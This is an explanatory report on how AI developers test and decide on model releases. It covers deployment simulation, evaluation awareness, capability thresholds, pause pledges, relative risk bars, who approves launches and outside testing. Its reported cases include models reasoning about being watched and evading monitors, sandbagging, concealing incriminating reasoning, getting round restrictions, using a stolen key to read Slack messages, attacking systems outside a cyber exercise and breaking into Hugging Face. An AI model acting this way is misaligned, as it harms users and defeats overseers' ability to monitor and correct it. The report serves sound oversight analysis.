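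The first measure shows whether a model can identify an evaluation when asked, but not whether it raises the possibility unprompted during a task. For the second, the researchers searched GPT-5.2's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes before it answers, for statements that it was being evaluated. These appeared in 0.018% of real conversations and in 1.2% to 26.8% of the samples from two groups of alignment tests. The third measure was metagaming, which is any reasoning about how the model will be graded or monitored. It appeared in 0.12% of real conversations and in 62% to 76% of the alignment tests. On all three measures, the rate in simulated conversations was within 2.6 times the rate in real ones.

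If a model suspects a test equally often in simulated and real conversations, its suspicions should affect how often it misbehaves in much the same way in both, so the forecast can still be accurate. This gives simulation an advantage over artificial tests, and a smaller one over OpenAI's challenging prompts, which also come from real conversations and so lack many of the obvious clues that they are tests.

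The task in the experiment was also easier than a real forecast. GPT-5.2 continued users' earlier conversations with GPT-5.2, so the previous replies were in its own style. A new model has to continue conversations that users had with another model, and it might detect the difference in style.

### Simulating an agent's tools

An agent may make hundreds of tool calls in a single task, and each result depends on files, websites and services that have changed since the original conversation. If an unreleased model repeated the task on live systems, it might also cause the damage that OpenAI is trying to predict. OpenAI therefore uses another language model to simulate the results that the tools would have returned.

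Williams and colleagues tested this on about 120,000 tasks that OpenAI employees had given Codex, the company's coding agent. They gave the tool simulator the original record of the task, a copy of the code from that time, a database of past tool calls and their results, and read-only access to network services. The original record lets the simulator reproduce details such as a temporary service failure, which matter because unexpected failures often lead agents to misbehave.

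To measure how realistic the simulation was, the researchers showed a judge model the real and simulated versions of the same task and asked which was real. Simulations made without additional information fooled the judge 11.6% of the time, and those made with all of it did so 49.5% of the time, about the rate expected from guessing. When GPT-5.4 repeated its own past tasks in the simulation, its rates of misbehaviour were, by OpenAI's account, "just about" within the margin of error of the real ones. These results show that the simulator can reproduce an existing model's known behaviour, but not yet that it can forecast a new model's behaviour. A new model may use its tools differently from the original, leaving the simulator to invent more of the tools' output.

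### What outsiders can do with public conversations

Only the developer has its users' private conversations. Other researchers can use WildChat, the public collection behind the Australian usage figures, which contains about a million conversations from 2023 and 2024. Williams and colleagues had GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 write new final answers in 100,000 of these conversations. The average error was 2.44, compared with 1.75 for recent private conversations. When the researchers used the results to predict which of two models would misbehave less in a given category, they were right 63.9% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

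*Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?* (Sheahan and Carroll, 2026) extended an earlier test of predicted misbehavior rates to five OpenAI models. It found that 95% of the predictions were within a factor of about 11 of the real rate. The rates compared ranged over four orders of magnitude, so a developer can still use the predictions to estimate roughly how common a fault is, but not to decide between two similar candidates.

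The errors were about 37 times larger for the six categories most closely related to agents' work, such as lying about tools or falsely claiming to have finished a task. WildChat contains very little agent work. About two-thirds of the conversations that Sheahan and Carroll used had at most two user messages, and 3% consisted of a single greeting.

Outsiders also usually can't read a model's full chain of thought, and reading it helps a grader distinguish a lie from a mistake. When Sheahan and Carroll hid it from the grader, the average error in the dishonesty categories rose only from 3.6 to 4.0. But the error for concealed uncertainty roughly tripled, probably because the grader could no longer see what the model had been unsure about.

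Anyone can use public conversations, unlike private ones, to compare models from different companies. Sheahan and Carroll collected answers from 15 models by four developers to 10,000 WildChat prompts. They asked GPT-5.4 to flag any answer it considered misaligned, without giving it a list of categories. Eleven of the models also had scores from Petri, Anthropic's tool for testing models in invented high-stakes situations, and the two methods ranked 53 of the 55 possible pairs in the same order. As a judge, GPT-5.4 might favour other OpenAI models. Replacing it with o3 changed the results little, but o3 is also an OpenAI model, so the concern remains.

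The agreement is surprising, because WildChat consists mostly of brief, everyday chats, whereas Petri tests for deception and attempts to escape oversight. Sheahan and Carroll offer two explanations but don't know which is correct. A model's everyday answers may give some indication of how it would behave when the stakes are high. Or Petri's overall scores may mostly reflect ordinary faults, such as invented facts and poor judgement about when to refuse, in which case neither method is a good test of high-stakes behaviour.

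### The simulation of 54,000 coding tasks

The same uncertainty affects the most prominent use of deployment simulation so far. Before releasing GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, OpenAI took 54,218 tasks that employees had given Codex and had both Astra and GPT-5.6 Sol produce a new final turn for each, with simulated tools. A monitor then rated any misbehaviour from 0 to 4. Level 3 covers actions that a reasonable user would probably not expect and would strongly object to, such as deleting stored data without asking.

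Astra received 34 flags at level 3 or above, 53% fewer than Sol's 73. If the two models were equally likely to misbehave, a split this uneven would occur by chance less than once in a thousand times. If the flags are treated as independent, the data are compatible with a reduction of about 30% to 69%. Flags at levels 1 and 2 also fell, from 19.46% of tasks to 13.62%, though Astra was flagged more often than Sol for searching for passwords and other credentials. In one level 3 case, an employee asked Astra to investigate duplicate notifications, and Astra took a secret key from a running service and used it to read Slack messages.

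Neither model received a level 4 flag, which OpenAI reserves for actions that are part of a broader misaligned plan. By the rule of three, the true rate of such actions could still be as high as one in 18,000 tasks, even if the monitor would have recognised every one.

OpenAI cited the simulation in its public summary to support the claim that Astra is "better aligned" than Sol. One objection is that ordinary tasks can't support such a general claim. Alignment concerns how a model would act in all sorts of situations, including rare ones where it has a strong reason to break the rules and little chance of being caught, and a sample of ordinary tasks contains few of these. The number of flags would fall whether Astra had learned to respect limits in general or only to avoid the particular actions that monitors tend to flag.

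OpenAI replies that the simulation was only part of its evidence. It also tested Astra in situations unlike those in its training, including some devised after training had finished. In one of these, the model ran into a warning or restriction while working. Sol looked for a way around it in 64% of attempts and Astra in 19%. This is the right kind of evidence, since a model that had only learned to avoid familiar traps should do worse on new ones. But these artificial tests bring back the problem of evaluation awareness, which deployment simulation was supposed to reduce.

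Even in the simulation of real tasks, Astra's reasoning showed signs of evaluation awareness in 9.6% of cases, compared with 2.8% for Sol and 0.76% in the original records, which came from several models. OpenAI repeated the comparison using only tasks where neither model had shown such signs, and Astra still received about 57% fewer level 3 flags than Sol. Astra's written suspicions therefore don't explain its lower rate, but it may have had others that it didn't write down.

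Another difficulty is that the monitor judged misbehaviour from the models' chains of thought, and OpenAI found that Astra is less likely than Sol to include incriminating information there. Some of the improvement could therefore be better concealment. Concealment could explain all of it only if the monitor were less than half as likely to catch a serious case from Astra as one from Sol (34/73, or 47%). That seems unlikely for actions that leave visible traces, such as deleting data, but more plausible for deception. The simulation is therefore good evidence that Astra takes fewer destructive actions on ordinary coding tasks, but weaker evidence that it is more honest.

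Outside testers also had reservations. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, put Astra in simulated cybersecurity exercises that it had already failed and where internet access seemed to be available by accident. When the instructions did not mention the internet, Astra attacked targets outside the exercise in 60 of 499 attempts. When the instructions more explicitly ruled out using the internet, it did so in 2 of 500. Astra often remarked that the environment might be simulated, so it is unclear whether it would attack real systems. Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, found low rates of misbehaviour, but it also found signs that Astra was aware of being evaluated in 41% to 51% of samples, depending on how long Astra reasoned. Apollo concluded that the low rates were not substantial evidence for or against Astra's alignment.

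On 9 September, six days after the release, OpenAI added several caveats to the system card. It now says that the absence of failures in its tests doesn't establish that Astra is reliable in other settings, and that readers should consider the results together with the remaining failures, evaluation awareness and the limits of monitoring. It also says the Codex simulation is most useful for judging risks inside the company, because employees' tasks differ from those of customers. The simulation still supports the narrower claim that Astra is likely to receive about half as many serious flags as Sol on the kind of coding work OpenAI's employees do. As in the workplace tests, though, Sol is a weak baseline. OpenAI found in June that GPT-5.6 was more inclined than GPT-5.5 to go beyond what users intended, so part of Astra's improvement may only have reversed that decline.

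## What makes a safety step critical

A safety step is critical only if the developer must complete it before the model can harm the people the step protects, and if a failure stops the release until the developer fixes the problem. The standard example is a blocking evaluation run before anyone uses the model, but an expert review or a check that a safeguard works can also be critical. A developer can learn a lot from a forecast, such as OpenAI's simulation of coding tasks, but the forecast isn't critical if the developer hasn't decided what result would stop a release.

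A developer measures a tracked metric before each release but releases the model even if the result is bad. Before releasing GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI found that the model's monitorability, meaning how reliably monitors can detect bad behaviour from its reasoning and actions, was lower than GPT-5.6 Sol's. In adversarial tests, Astra could deliberately underperform without being caught, and it sometimes evaded OpenAI's internal monitors during sabotage tasks. OpenAI reported the decline, promised to keep investigating and released the model, noting that Astra broke safety restrictions less often than Sol overall. That may well justify the decision, but a decline of this size in monitorability didn't block the launch.

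Some tests have no failing result. For example, a developer might ask biologists which laboratory techniques a model explains best, only to decide what to test next.

Developers can also add some safeguards after launch, which is sensible when the early harm is small and reversible. If users find a new version long-winded, for instance, the developer can fix this by changing its instructions. But a safeguard added later can't undo irreversible harm, such as an epidemic. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) reserves its closest tracking for abilities whose harm would be immediate or impossible to remedy, among other criteria.

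Which people need protection before a given step depends on the type of harm. An A/B test gives some users the new version, so a check that finishes after the test comes too late to protect them. An agent can harm people outside the company while only staff are using it, or even during training.

Outsiders rarely see the effect of a critical step, because developers usually fix a failing model before the failure becomes public. A test that has never stopped a release may be a formality, or it may have led developers to fix problems early. The best public evidence that a step is critical is a written rule that defines failure, together with a case in which the developer followed the rule to its own disadvantage.

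### Four cases

OpenAI's biological-weapons tests cover five stages of making and using a weapon, from the initial idea to its release, and include questions about fixing laboratory problems. A high score doesn't stop the launch by itself. It leads the company to ask whether its safeguards are good enough, so the rule is:

release only if the model is below the threshold **or** the safeguards are sufficient

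The test and the safeguards review therefore make up the critical step together. A falsely low test score is especially dangerous because the company may then never carry out the review. OpenAI treats every test score as a lower bound, since people may later find ways to make the model perform better.

Until May 2025, OpenAI only tracked its models' hallucination scores. It then promised to block launches over hallucination. Every current model hallucinates sometimes, so the promise can affect releases only if someone sets a limit. OpenAI did not name one, so outsiders cannot check whether a model's score should stop its release.

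OpenAI didn't track sycophancy as a metric in its release process before the GPT-4o episode. The test it added afterwards is critical only if a bad enough score would stop a release. GPT-5's improvement over GPT-4o doesn't show that a bad score would, because a model can do better than its predecessor even if the company has set no pass mark.

The clearest of the four cases is the alignment evaluation that Astra-class models must pass before OpenAI's staff can use them widely. OpenAI calls this evaluation blocking. But it can't prevent harm during training and testing, when the critical steps are the ones that keep the model contained. In July 2026, for example, agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

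OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes one such step. If the company's monitors detect a likely breach of a critical security boundary, staff are expected to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that it is a false alarm. By November, according to OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), a model also had to pass one safety review before moving from research to internal use and another before moving to external use.

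### Thresholds in three frameworks

Unlike hallucination, the ability to explain advanced biology is not a fault, and many customers want it. Developers therefore use capability thresholds to decide when an ability calls for more protection. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, an overview by an organisation that evaluates AI models, finds such thresholds in the policies of twelve developers, including the three below.

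| | OpenAI | Anthropic | Google DeepMind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Version | 2, April 2025 | 3.4, July 2026 | 3.1, April 2026 |
| Dangerous abilities covered | Biology and chemistry, cyberattack, AI self-improvement | Chemical and biological weapons, sabotage by misaligned AI, automated research | Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, cyberattack, manipulation, automated AI research and misalignment |
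| What inadequate protection can hold up | Release at the High level, development at the Critical level | Development and release, but only in certain competitive situations | Release, some internal use and, if security is poor, development |

OpenAI's framework covers harm that could kill or gravely injure thousands of people or cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. In biology, a model reaches the High threshold if it gives people with basic technical training meaningfully more help in creating a known threat than the tools available in 2021 did. OpenAI must then have safeguards against misuse in place before releasing the model. A model reaches the Critical threshold if it can help an expert develop a highly dangerous new threat, or can carry out the whole process of making a biological threat without human intervention. At that level, the framework calls for OpenAI to halt development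 until it has specified adequate safeguards.

The High safeguards must "sufficiently minimize" the risk. AI Lab Watch's *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* objects that the framework doesn't state how sure the company has to be, and concludes that it "isn't much of a commitment". The objection is a good one, because two managers could apply the same rule to the same evidence and disagree if one wants to be 70% sure and the other 99%.

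For each threshold, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) separates what the company plans to do from what it thinks the whole industry should do. The two differ widely for models that could replace the rare experts needed to develop new biological weapons. Anthropic thinks every developer should be able to argue convincingly that its model wouldn't make even well-resourced attackers significantly more likely to cause a catastrophe. Its own plan is to extend protections at least as strong as its existing ones to more kinds of use, and to advise policymakers on detecting such threats. Anthropic could therefore sell a model that crosses the threshold without meeting the standard it recommends for the industry.

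Anthropic's threshold for automated research depends on whether models could replace all its research scientists and engineers at no more than five times the cost, or whether AI has doubled the rate of progress. Doubling means making two years' progress in one, so if training normally becomes 9 times more effective each year, it would have to become 81 times (9 × 9) more effective in one year.

In July 2026 Anthropic clarified that a model crosses this part of the threshold only if progress actually accelerates. Suppose progress would have slowed from 9-fold to 3-fold a year without AI, and AI kept it at 9-fold. The model would not have crossed this part of the threshold, even though AI would be responsible for much of the progress. This is because Anthropic wants to detect the start of runaway self-improvement, and a steady overall rate suggests that the trend will continue rather than accelerate.

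Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) sets "alert thresholds" that come before its main thresholds. They are meant to flag a model that might reach a dangerous level before Google next assesses it fully. When a model reaches an alert threshold, Google investigates how close it is to the dangerous level and prepares a response, usually more safeguards. If the model is still far from that level, Google may move the alert threshold instead. This is reasonable if the warning was too sensitive, but Google makes that decision itself. Frontier Risk's *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1* calls the latest version an improvement but criticises its reliance on internal judgement.

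### When a threshold cannot be ruled out

Tests often leave it unclear whether a model has crossed a threshold. Weak tests make release easier if a developer treats an unclear result as a pass. Treating it as a failure gives the developer a reason to improve the tests, because weak ones then make release harder.

Anthropic's 2024 policy required the company to make a positive case that a model was far enough from the thresholds. Some current thresholds apply even when the danger is uncertain. Anthropic's sabotage threshold applies once it is plausible that a widely trusted AI system could make a later catastrophe much more likely. One of Google's applies when the company can't rule out that a model would significantly undermine human control.

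In August 2026, early tests suggested that OpenAI's Astra might have reached the Critical level in cybersecurity. According to OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), the company paused only the internal work on Astra that didn't meet stricter security requirements, and began monitoring every use of the model as an agent.

This was not a complete halt, but it doesn't clearly break the framework, which calls for a halt only until OpenAI has "specified" suitable safeguards. A company can specify safeguards in a day, so the clause requires much less than it seems to. OpenAI did more than the clause requires by keeping many tasks paused until they met the new requirements.

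The framework also said that OpenAI expected to update it before any model reached Critical. On 18 August, Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported that the rewrite was under way. Two weeks later, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* announced that the model had met the existing Critical threshold. There are good reasons to revise rules written before anyone had seen such a model, but a developer that does so while deciding about a particular model knows how each requirement would affect that model, and may be tempted to choose requirements it can meet.

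### What Anthropic removed from its pause pledge

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) publicly committed the company not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without measures to keep the risk acceptable. If Anthropic couldn't protect a model adequately, it would have to stop training or deploying it, whatever other companies did.

The version that took effect on 24 February 2026 removed this unconditional promise. Anthropic now promises to delay development and release in two situations. If it has a clear lead, it will wait until it can make a strong argument that the catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead. If all its relevant competitors have strong safety measures, it will wait until its own are at least as good.

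Both promises apply only to models that have crossed the threshold for automated AI research. They wouldn't cover a model that could help design a new biological weapon but couldn't do the work of Anthropic's researchers. They also wouldn't cover the situation that led Anthropic to change the policy, in which a competitor with weak safeguards is close behind. Anthropic says it would "strongly consider" a pause in other cases, but doesn't promise one.

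Anthropic argues that if careful developers stop while others continue, the least careful will set the pace, and the careful ones will no longer be able to do safety research on the most advanced models. This is a serious argument, but it depends on the assumption that Anthropic, by building such models itself, makes other developers more careful to a greater degree than it makes them hurry. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, the commentator Zvi doubts that the benefits outweigh the harm. He thinks Anthropic encourages others to race by racing itself, and that even the standards it hopes to spread are far too low.

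GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis of the change, concludes that honesty about constraints is better than a commitment the company won't keep, but warns that other companies may use the change as an excuse to weaken their own commitments. The change also makes Anthropic's conduct harder for outsiders to judge. Under the old pledge, they could ask the fairly simple question of whether Anthropic had proceeded without adequate protection. Now they must also judge how far ahead Anthropic is and how good its competitors' safeguards are.

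Anthropic can still pause, and on 30 November 2026 its chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that it had paused the general release of new advanced models and delayed the early training of its next one by six weeks. Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* reports that he called the training delay proactive, rather than a response to a particular danger. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, the essay announcing these steps, Amodei (2026) writes that safety depends partly on whether developers are "willing (or required)" to hold back a model when something looks wrong. Much of what Anthropic does was required before the February change and is now voluntary. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Plans AI Development Pace Framework by Jan. 15, 2027* (2026) reports that a further policy, on the pace of development, is due by 15 January 2027.

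### Absolute and relative bars

The old Anthropic pledge set an absolute bar, a level of risk that every model had to stay below. A relative bar requires only that a model be no worse than another one. Relative bars are easier to apply because a developer can run both models on the same prompts with the same grader. If the grader misses half the unsafe answers from each, the comparison still shows which model is safer. An absolute bar requires a good estimate of how often the model gives unsafe answers and a decision about what rate is acceptable.

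But the result of a relative test depends heavily on the model chosen for comparison. Suppose one assistant's rate of unsafe answers rises from 0.010% to 0.012%, while another's falls from 5% to 4%. The first fails a strict relative test and the second passes, although the second is more than 300 times as likely to give an unsafe answer.

Anthropic's system cards often use a relative argument, saying that a new model is no more capable than one the company has already released. The current policy encourages this. Apart from a Risk Report every three to six months, Anthropic must publish a new risk analysis for a public release only if the model is significantly more capable than every model whose main catastrophic risks it has already analysed. Under OpenAI's framework, a fine-tuned version of a model that was below the High threshold ordinarily needs no further safety measures either. The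 full argument needs several premises:

1. The risks of the old model are acceptable.
2. The new model is no better at anything dangerous.
3. The new model is no more inclined to misbehave.
4. The new model's safeguards are at least as effective.
5. People will use the new model in much the same ways, and no more often.
6. If premises 2 to 5 are true, the new model's risks are no greater than the old one's.
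7. Therefore, the new model's risks are acceptable.

The first premise is about the present, so the old model's past approval isn't enough to establish it. Users may since have discovered abilities that the developer missed. The old model may also have been available only to approved organisations, as Claude Mythos is. Its risks may be acceptable under those conditions, but that is a poor reason to offer an equally capable model to everyone.

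The second premise is easy to overstate, because a small test can miss a real difference. It is also wrong to compare overall capability, because a model can be weaker on average but better at biology. Even the snapshots of Claude Opus 4.6 had different strengths in dangerous capabilities.

Capability tests can't support the third premise. GPT-5.6 was more inclined than GPT-5.5 to go beyond what users intended, and a model could develop that fault without becoming more capable. The fifth premise matters because harm depends on how much people use the model. If the new model costs a tenth as much and people use it ten times as often, the same failure rate produces ten times as many failures.

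A shorter version of the argument is that anyone who wants dangerous help can already get it from the old model. It works best for deliberate misuse, provided that the old model is available to the same people. It doesn't work for a model's own misbehaviour, such as an agent deleting a customer's files, because the customer is harmed even if another agent might have deleted them too.

For a small update with similar users and safeguards, the full argument can still be sound, and it saves the developer from repeating expensive tests for little benefit. Problems arise when a developer uses the conclusion about one model as the first premise of an argument about the next.

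### How small losses add up

Suppose that a developer allows each release to have a harm rate up to 10% higher than the last. After n releases, the permitted rate is

r × 1.1ⁿ

where r is the rate for the original model. If the original gave 10 harmful answers per 100,000, the eighth release after it may give 21.4, because 1.1⁸ is about 2.14. After 24 releases the permitted rate is nearly ten times the original. A limit of 5% per release delays the doubling until the fifteenth release but doesn't prevent it.

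Many faults become less common as models improve, so an assistant may never come close to these limits. The most worrying faults are those that help a product succeed. If users keep rewarding slightly more flattery, the developer has a reason to let it increase to the limit.

Drift can also occur without any official allowance, because small changes are hard to detect. Detecting a rise from 10 to 11 per 100,000 with 80% power takes about 16 million answers from each model, by the sample-size formula for comparing two separate sets of answers. After eight 10% increases the rate would reach 21.4, and detecting that total rise takes only about 190,000 answers from each model. So a developer that compares each model only with its predecessor could find no significant change eight times in a row while the rate more than doubled. A comparison with the original model would probably reveal the problem.

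Google's framework partly protects against this. To check whether a new version is materially more capable, Google compares it with the last version that had a full assessment, so several small gains can add up to a change that requires another full assessment. Anthropic's baseline can move more easily, because a model analyzed in a system card can become part of the baseline for the next model. But Anthropic must also examine the absolute remaining risk in each regular Risk Report, which gives it a chance to notice what the separate comparisons missed.

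It seems best to use both a fixed limit and a comparison with the previous model. The limit should decide whether a model can be released, and a decline from the previous model should lead to an investigation even if the new model is still within the limit. Fixed limits can also drift if a company rewrites them whenever a model is about to cross them, but a published limit leaves a record of the change.

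### What competitors have released

A developer can also compare its model with those of other companies. All three frameworks allow this, on different conditions.

OpenAI's framework lets the company adjust its safeguards if it rigorously confirms that a competitor has released a highly dangerous model without comparable protection. OpenAI must also judge that the change won't meaningfully increase the overall risk, acknowledge the change publicly, and keep its own safeguards stronger than the competitor's. Elsewhere, the framework lists the risk from other companies' models among the ordinary factors in judging whether safeguards are sufficient, without these conditions.

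Google considers whether other public models are similarly capable and poorly protected. If they are, it assumes that its own release probably adds little risk. Anthropic calls this kind of reasoning marginal risk analysis. If such reasoning plays a major part in a decision to go ahead, Anthropic must explain how its models and safeguards compare with its competitors', what benefits it expects, and what it has done to warn the public and encourage regulation. It also needs approval from beyond its management.

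Such clauses are easiest to justify when a dangerous ability is already freely available. Withholding another model then denies ordinary users its benefits while barely hindering attackers, and it may drive users to a less careful company.

Whether relaxing one assistant's safeguards increases overall risk depends largely on whether attackers look for the weakest model. Suppose that 1,000 people want help with a serious crime, and that a popular assistant blocks 99% of such requests while a little-known competitor blocks none. If all 1,000 go to the competitor, weakening the popular assistant changes nothing. But if 900 use the popular assistant because they already have it, 9 of them get help, and that number rises to 360 if the company relaxes its safeguards to block only 60%. The company would still meet OpenAI's condition about competitors, because its safeguards would be far stronger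 than the competitor's, but it would clearly fail the condition about overall risk. The overall-risk condition is therefore more important, and it is also much harder to check.

If every careful company uses the least careful one as its reference, the least careful company sets the standard for the whole industry. Each company's decision to relax its precautions may add little risk given what the others are doing, even though all the companies would have been safer if none had relaxed. Anthropic thinks outside bodies can best solve this kind of problem by holding all the leading developers to the same standard.

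Competitor clauses are much harder to defend for misaligned models than for misuse, because one company's rogue agent doesn't replace another's. Google's framework partly reflects this. It lists competitors' models as a factor in judging deployment safeguards against misuse, but not against misalignment. It still allows comparisons with competitors when deciding how well to protect a model's weights from theft.

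A competitor clause can also raise standards. Anthropic promises to make a significant effort to match any competitor's safeguard that is significantly better than its own, if it could do so at similar or lower cost. It won't necessarily delay a release to do this. The promise depends on what competitors reveal about their safeguards, and Anthropic admits that it often won't have enough information to know whether its competitor commitments apply.

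## Who decides, with how much time and what outside checks

When a developer's rules don't clearly settle whether to release an assistant, the decision depends on who makes it, how long the testers have had, and whether anyone outside the company has seen the evidence.

### Who can say no

At OpenAI, a group of senior safety staff called the Safety Advisory Group reviews the evidence. According to OpenAI, the group may recommend approving the release, testing further or strengthening the protections. The chief executive, or someone he designates, then accepts or rejects the recommendation. *OpenAI Revamps Safety Protocol*, an account of the company's first framework, notes that the chief executive also appointed the group's members.

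OpenAI's board can reverse the chief executive's decision, and its Safety and Security Committee can halt a release. Under a memorandum the company signed with California's attorney general in October 2025, the committee can do so even if the model is within the company's risk thresholds.

At Anthropic, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer decide whether to release a model after receiving the test report and an internal critique of it. The company's 2025 policy required them to inform the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an independent body that elects some of the directors, before going ahead, but they did not need either body's consent. The current policy requires approval from people outside management in some cases, including when Anthropic relies heavily on what competitors have released.

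| Company | Who advises | Who decides | Who can overrule |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Safety Advisory Group | Chief executive or delegate | Board; its safety committee can halt a release |
| Anthropic | Testing teams and an internal critic | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer | Approval from beyond management in some cases |
| Google DeepMind | Testing and safety teams | Internal governance councils | Not specified |
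| Microsoft | Staff who assess the model | Executives in charge of AI governance, or delegates | Not specified |
| Meta | Internal and outside researchers | Senior decision-makers | Not specified |

The last three rows are based on frameworks the companies published in February 2025, and Google has since revised its framework. These three frameworks name nobody who can overrule a particular release decision, though any company's board can replace its managers. None of the five companies publishes how often its decision-makers have rejected their advisers' recommendations.

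Suppose the chief executive wants to launch on Thursday and a safety reviewer objects. If the reviewer can only give advice, the chief executive can launch anyway and at most has to defend the decision later. If the reviewer has a veto, the launch has to wait until the reviewer has finished reading the evidence and consents. A right to delay is weaker than a veto because the launch goes ahead unless the reviewer steps in, and the decision returns to the chief executive when the delay ends. To use that right, the reviewer has to learn of the problem by Wednesday.

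OpenAI's board committee can stop a launch, but its advisory group can only give advice. The committee's members are outside directors who depend on staff to tell them what is wrong. In November 2026 OpenAI wrote that its safety determinations "may be reviewed" with the advisory group and overseen by the committee, so it is unclear whether either body sees every release. The status of the staff who supply the evidence is also disputed. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI preparedness team*, relays a Financial Times report that in July OpenAI disbanded its team for assessing catastrophic risks. OpenAI denies this and says the team remains.

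### When a required approval was missing

OpenAI and Microsoft once had a joint Deployment Safety Board that was supposed to review major new models before either company released them, which formally gave it a power close to a veto.

In *OpenAI Insiders Warn of a 'Reckless' Race for Dominance* (2024), Kevin Roose of The New York Times reported a claim by Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, that Microsoft had tested a version of its Bing search engine with an unreleased GPT-4 in India without waiting for the safety board's approval. Microsoft at first denied that the trials had used GPT-4. After the article appeared, the company said that Bing had run small trials with an early version of the model, and confirmed that the safety board had not reviewed them beforehand but had approved them later.

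Another dispute concerns what OpenAI's directors knew. Keach Hagey reports in *The Secrets and Misdirection Behind Sam Altman's Firing From OpenAI* (2025) that Altman told the directors in late 2022 that the safety board had approved three enhancements to GPT-4. Helen Toner, then a director, asked for proof and found that the safety board had approved only one. Hagey also reports that Altman later told Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, that OpenAI's lawyers considered a review of GPT-4 Turbo unnecessary. The company's top lawyer told Murati he didn't know where Altman had got that impression.

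OpenAI's public answer to questions about this period is a review by the law firm WilmerHale. In March 2024 the company said the directors had dismissed Altman the previous November because of a breakdown in trust, not concerns about product safety. That statement doesn't establish which features had been approved. Microsoft admitted the essential fact of the Indian case, so it is better established than the account of the three enhancements, which rests on Hagey's reporting.

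Microsoft's engineers were able to start the trial in India without the required approval, and later approval couldn't protect people who had already used the model. The trials were small and may have done no harm, but nobody had checked that in advance. Toner discovered the missing approvals only because she asked for documents. OpenAI now requires a safety review before each new stage of use, and these reviews will be harder to skip if engineers can't open access to a model until they have a recorded approval.

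### What testers can do in a week

Testers can speed up some of their work by using more computers. A model can answer thousands of separate prompts at once, and an automated grader can mark the answers overnight. Other work can't be sped up this way. A study of how a month's use affects people has to run for a month. When a test reveals a fault, the developer has to fix it and test again. If that takes four days, a one-week schedule leaves time for only one repair.

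A short schedule does the most harm to the search for unknown faults. If testers would need 60 days on average to find a hidden fault, and have the same chance of finding it each day until they do, their chance of finding it is about 11% within a week and about 63% within 60 days.

Press accounts suggest that OpenAI's schedules became much shorter. In *OpenAI promised to make its AI safe. Employees say it 'failed' its first test* (2024), Verma, Tiku and Zakrzewski of The Washington Post reported that the company had squeezed its tests of GPT-4o for catastrophic risks into a single week and had invited staff to a launch party before it knew the results. A member of the testing team agreed that the schedule had been tight but said the tests were sufficient. OpenAI said it hadn't cut corners, though it recognised that the launch had been stressful for its staff.

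Cristina Criddle of the Financial Times reported in *OpenAI slashes AI model safety testing time* (2025) that some testers now had days for work that had once taken months. A GPT-4 tester told her that some dangerous capabilities had been discovered only two months into the tests. OpenAI replied that it had made its tests more efficient, partly through automation. This is a good answer for tests with fixed questions, but it doesn't address the slow discovery that the GPT-4 tester described.

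METR said it had relatively little time to test OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini before their release, according to TechCrunch's *OpenAI partner says it had relatively little time*. METR thought more effort would have drawn better performance out of the models, so its scores may have understated their abilities. OpenAI denied that it was compromising on safety.

Critics also objected that OpenAI sometimes tested earlier versions of a model instead of the one it released. In Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Survey Responses* (2025), OpenAI says that outside testers of o3 received both early versions and the final candidates. That answers the objection for o3, but access to the final version doesn't help testers much if they have only a few days before release.

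By November 2026, OpenAI was saying that new requirements were slowing its releases and that it held models back when it needed more time. Its decision to hold back GPT-6.1 Astra supports this. But the company has not published a minimum testing period, so it could shorten testing again without breaking any stated rule.

Investigators can run short of time even after an incident. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) reports that the three outside researchers who investigated the Hugging Face attack had two days on site at OpenAI at first, and six in all. They had so much material that they delegated much of the analysis to AI agents, whose judgement they considered significantly worse than a human researcher's. Mother Jones' parent organisation has sued OpenAI, but these details come from the researchers' own account.

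### What outside testers receive

OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) describes three kinds of outside checks. Independent laboratories test early versions of a model with their own methods. For GPT-5, testers in biology and cybersecurity received versions with and without safeguards, and several organisations could read the model's chain of thought. Subject-matter experts try their own scenarios and judge how much the model would help a novice. In a methodology review, outsiders examine the company's tests instead of running their own.

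OpenAI used a methodology review for gpt-oss, a model whose weights anyone can download. The company had trained a version of the model to be as dangerous as possible, to see what an attacker could do with it. Few outsiders could have repeated such an expensive experiment, so reviewers spent several weeks critiquing the method instead. Their recommendations were not binding, but OpenAI published which ones it had adopted and gave reasons for rejecting the others.

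OpenAI offers to pay all its outside testers, though some decline, and says payment never depends on the results. It also reviews and approves what they publish, to protect confidential information and check the facts. One contract treats the output of any unreleased model, including snapshots, as confidential. A serious fault in an early snapshot can therefore stay secret after OpenAI releases a repaired version, unless the company agrees to disclose it.

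Government testers also depend on the companies' cooperation. In August 2024, OpenAI and Anthropic agreed to give the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation, which then had a different name, access to major new models before and after their release. In June 2026, President Trump ordered a voluntary scheme for government scrutiny of advanced models before release, according to Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026). These arrangements do not allow the center, the UK AI Security Institute, METR or Apollo Research to veto a release.

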